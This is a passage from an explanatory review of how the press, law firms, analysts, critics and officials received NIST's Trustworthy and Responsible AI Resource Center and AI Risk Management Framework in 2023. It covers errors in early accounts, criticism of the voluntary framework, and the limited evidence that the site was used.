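Several early accounts share Nextgov's wording. infoDOCKET's *NIST Launches Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center* (2023), an item on a library news site, reprints Nextgov's first two paragraphs with credit. Futurum Group's *NIST Launches the Trustworthy & Responsible Artificial Intelligence Resource Center*, a comment from a technology analyst firm, also credits Nextgov. It repeats Nextgov's mistake of calling the AI RMF the "AI Resource Management Framework", a few lines before giving the correct name.

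ANSI's notice of 30 March credited no one but used the same phrase as Nextgov, "easy access to previously issued materials". Either could have borrowed from the other, or both from a text by NIST. ANSI left out the words "much of", so its notice described the AIRC as a repository for "current federal guidance on AI", which is even further from NIST's plan. The four accounts are therefore closer to one description than to four independent ones.

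### Advice and praise for business readers

Foley & Lardner, a US law firm, gave the most practical advice. It told companies to consider the technical, legal, reputational, social and ethical sides of an AI system together, and to involve the people who create, deploy, use or are affected by it. For the hospital group, that would mean asking clinicians and patients, as well as the IT department, about a diagnostic model. The firm called the AIRC "a valuable resource" but did not work through an example. The National Law Review republished the firm's article on 3 April.

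That July, Foley & Lardner lawyer Millendorf (2023) returned to the subject in *NIST's AI Risk Management Framework Helps Businesses Address AI Risk*. He pointed out that no law then proposed would require companies to use the AI RMF, but still advised businesses to consider it because regulators might ask to see the documents it produces and customers might find them reassuring. This is a better reason to visit the site than any in NIST's bulletin, which did not mention regulators.

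In its notice, ANSI listed the site's main contents, including links to workshops and training, but offered no opinion. The notice did not mention the planned standards tracker, which is a little odd, since a standards body's readers would have had an obvious use for one.

Shelly Kramer, an analyst at Futurum, was the most enthusiastic. She called the launch "exciting news" and the site "a great resource". She linked the launch to the open letter of 22 March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called for a pause in giant AI experiments. The letter had more than 27,000 signatures by the time she wrote.

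The letter came out eight days before the AIRC opened, which made the launch look timely. NIST was already planning the site in 2022, so the letter cannot have prompted it, and Kramer did not claim that it had. The letter also addressed a different problem, laboratories building very powerful models, while most of the AIRC's material is for any organisation with an AI system, including a hospital with scheduling software.

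Futurum discloses that it does or has done research, analysis and advisory work for many technology companies, including those mentioned in the article. Kramer held no shares in them. Futurum was writing about guidance for an industry that includes its clients, though this does not show that the praise was insincere. The only evidence Kramer gave for the site's value was a list of its contents.

### Smaller errors in the early accounts

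Digital Policy Alert also described the site in its database of government measures, in an entry titled *Launched NIST Artificial Intelligence Resource Center*. The House Science Committee named the AIRC in its charter for the October 2023 hearing at which Tabassi testified. Both gave the correct launch month but made other mistakes, as did some of the press.

| Source | Description | Correction |
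|---|---|---|
| Nextgov | The Roadmap would expand the Defense Department's testing and evaluation efforts | The Roadmap's item on testing covers AI systems in general |
| Foley & Lardner | NIST "will carry out" the Roadmap's activities with others, or other organisations will | NIST wrote that it or others "could" |
| Millendorf | The Playbook covers common situations "generally called profiles" | Profiles are separate documents |
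| Digital Policy Alert | The government body is an "other regulatory body" | NIST is a non-regulatory agency |
| FedTech | "Research Center", in the headline | Resource Center |
| Hearing charter | "Trustworthiness and Responsible AI Resource Center" | "Trustworthy", not "Trustworthiness" |
| MeriTalk, end of 2023 | NIST released the AIRC "alongside" the AI RMF | The AIRC opened two months later |

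Most of these are harmless. Digital Policy Alert's label matters more because it suggests the AIRC had legal powers. Foley & Lardner's "will" could also mislead a company into waiting for work NIST never committed to.

### What users told NIST

The only account of early user reaction comes from the site's own team. Reva Schwartz of NIST told FedTech in September 2023 that people wanted content in different formats and "to be able to search for things better". She also said users loved the explainer video about the AI RMF.

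Schwartz had an interest in the site's success, but she reported a complaint as well as a compliment, which makes her account more believable. The complaint was that users still wanted better ways to find things, nearly six months after NIST had promoted the Playbook's filters at the launch. The compliment was about a video explaining the framework, so it is weaker evidence about the site. Schwartz did not say how many people had commented or who they were.

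### Criticism of the framework

Lawyers were already asking for more detail before the AIRC opened. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Risks Guide Sets Starting Point for Compliance, Regulation* (2023), published on 1 February, Avi Gesser of the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton called the AI RMF a useful "issue-spotting document". But he said NIST had not made the hard choices about what was good or bad, and asked, "how am I supposed to call balls and strikes here?" His clients had questions about, for example, using AI to monitor the tone of customers' complaint calls, which were not easy to answer from the framework.

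Cassandra Gaedt-Sheckter of Gibson Dunn, another law firm, told Bloomberg Law that the draft Playbook had more useful suggestions than the framework, whose ideas might be too broad to apply easily to particular clients. She expected to use the Playbook when assessing the legal and social risks of clients' systems. Her comments are the closest thing to an outside endorsement of the AIRC's main content, though she made them two months before the site opened.

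The Association of Test Publishers, a trade group for companies that make and run tests, had similar complaints. In *ATP at Odds with the National Institute of Standards and Technology*, the group's general counsel, Alan Thiemann, objected that the AI RMF had no specific controls and no templates for industry profiles. The association had proposed a profile for its own industry and had heard nothing back. Thiemann also thought the AI RMF would be hard to combine with NIST's Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks, which he said were built around controls. That objection is weaker, because Tabassi told Congress that those frameworks, like the AI RMF, set out outcomes, and Thiemann conceded that the AI RMF's subcategories seemed to work much like controls.

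Others objected that the framework was voluntary. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, credits NIST with helping introduce a common language for risk. It also points out that companies are free to ignore the AI RMF and that NIST does not specify how much risk is acceptable. It concludes that the framework should not replace binding regulation.

NIST's answer, which Tabassi gave to Congress in 2023, was that a voluntary framework gives "flexibility to organizations of all sizes and in all sectors". NIST could not have made the framework binding on its own anyway. Flexibility is a good answer to people who want one set of controls for everybody, but it does not address the worry that a company might do nothing.

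The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, sided with NIST in a letter to two senators on 27 June. It wanted companies of all sizes to adopt the voluntary framework, "in particular for low-risk uses". *Affirmative safety* proposes its approach only for high-risk, advanced systems. The two positions are therefore compatible for the hospital's scheduling software, and the main dispute is about systems that could do much more damage.

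Some critics wanted changes for particular users. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023) recommended that federal agencies whose work involves civil rights set their risk tolerance so that AI does not violate those rights. The framework had let agencies choose their own risk tolerance, and this would give them one firm limit. The committee advises the government with NIST's support, so it is not a complete outsider. House Science Committee Democrats' *Letter to NIST Urging the Translation of the NIST AI Risk Management* (2023), dated the day before Tabassi's testimony, asked for the framework in languages other than English. NIST had said the AIRC was also for people outside the United States, some of whom would need a translation.

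A later paper is more relevant to the AIRC's purpose because it deals with what a playbook should contain. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) argues that organisations can appear to adopt the AI RMF while avoiding the costly work that would make it matter. It recommends that a playbook connect each activity to:

- the decision it should improve;
- the signal it produces, and who interprets that signal;
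- the authority needed to act;
- the corrections available.

If an entry in its inventory of AI systems looked worrying, the hospital would need to know who could switch off the scheduling software. The Playbook suggests putting someone in charge of the inventory, but that alone would not give them power over the systems listed. NIST deliberately leaves such details open to keep the Playbook non-prescriptive. The paper's evidence is limited to two simplified examples from consumer lending, so its advice might need adjusting for a hospital.

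### Evidence of use

Announcements and summaries show that people noticed the AIRC, but not that it helped anyone. One test of its usefulness would be whether hospitals that used the Playbook produced more complete inventories than those that didn't. Visitor figures would be weaker evidence, since a person can open a page without learning anything. NIST does not appear to have published visitor figures for 2023 or 2024.

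NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, June 13, 2023 Hybrid Meeting* (2023) record a talk by its director, Laurie Locascio, to the agency's outside advisers. She reported 14,000 calibrations in the previous 12 months and more than 100 billion requests a day to NIST's internet time service. She called the AIRC a "one-stop shop", but the minutes of her talk give no figures for its use. The site was less than three months old, so there may have been little to report.

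NIST's later statements were mostly about the framework. Tabassi told Congress that the AI RMF had been "exceptionally well-received", and NIST wrote in a fact sheet that "many" of the organisations that had worked on it were now implementing it and using the Playbook. Neither statement included a number. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024), which proposes a way to grade organisations' progress using the AI RMF, describes low implementation of AI ethics as widespread and potentially very harmful.

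In April 2023, two senators asked technology companies how they were adopting the AI RMF. One of them, John Hickenlooper, later said the replies showed that the framework was helping companies build accountability, transparency and fairness into their products, according to a hearing transcript from Tech Policy Press. But the replies were the companies' own accounts of their conduct, given to lawmakers who could regulate them.

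In a June 2023 letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce described its efforts to promote the AI RMF, including hosting a discussion between NIST and European digital attachés. The letter did not mention the AIRC, which had launched three months earlier. One omission is weak evidence, but it suggests that a business group could promote the framework without thinking of the website.

Outside experts review NIST's laboratories, but the National Academies' *An Assessment of Selected Divisions of the Information Technology Laboratory* covers fiscal year 2021, before the AIRC launched in March 2023.

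The remaining evidence is citations. The House committee's hearing charter links to the AIRC's home page and cites its copy of the Roadmap, without assessing either. Among scholarly works, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) cites the glossary at its AIRC address. But for the Playbook, it cites the January 2023 version on NIST's main website, which predates the AIRC. Counting links to the AIRC would therefore miss some readers of the same material.
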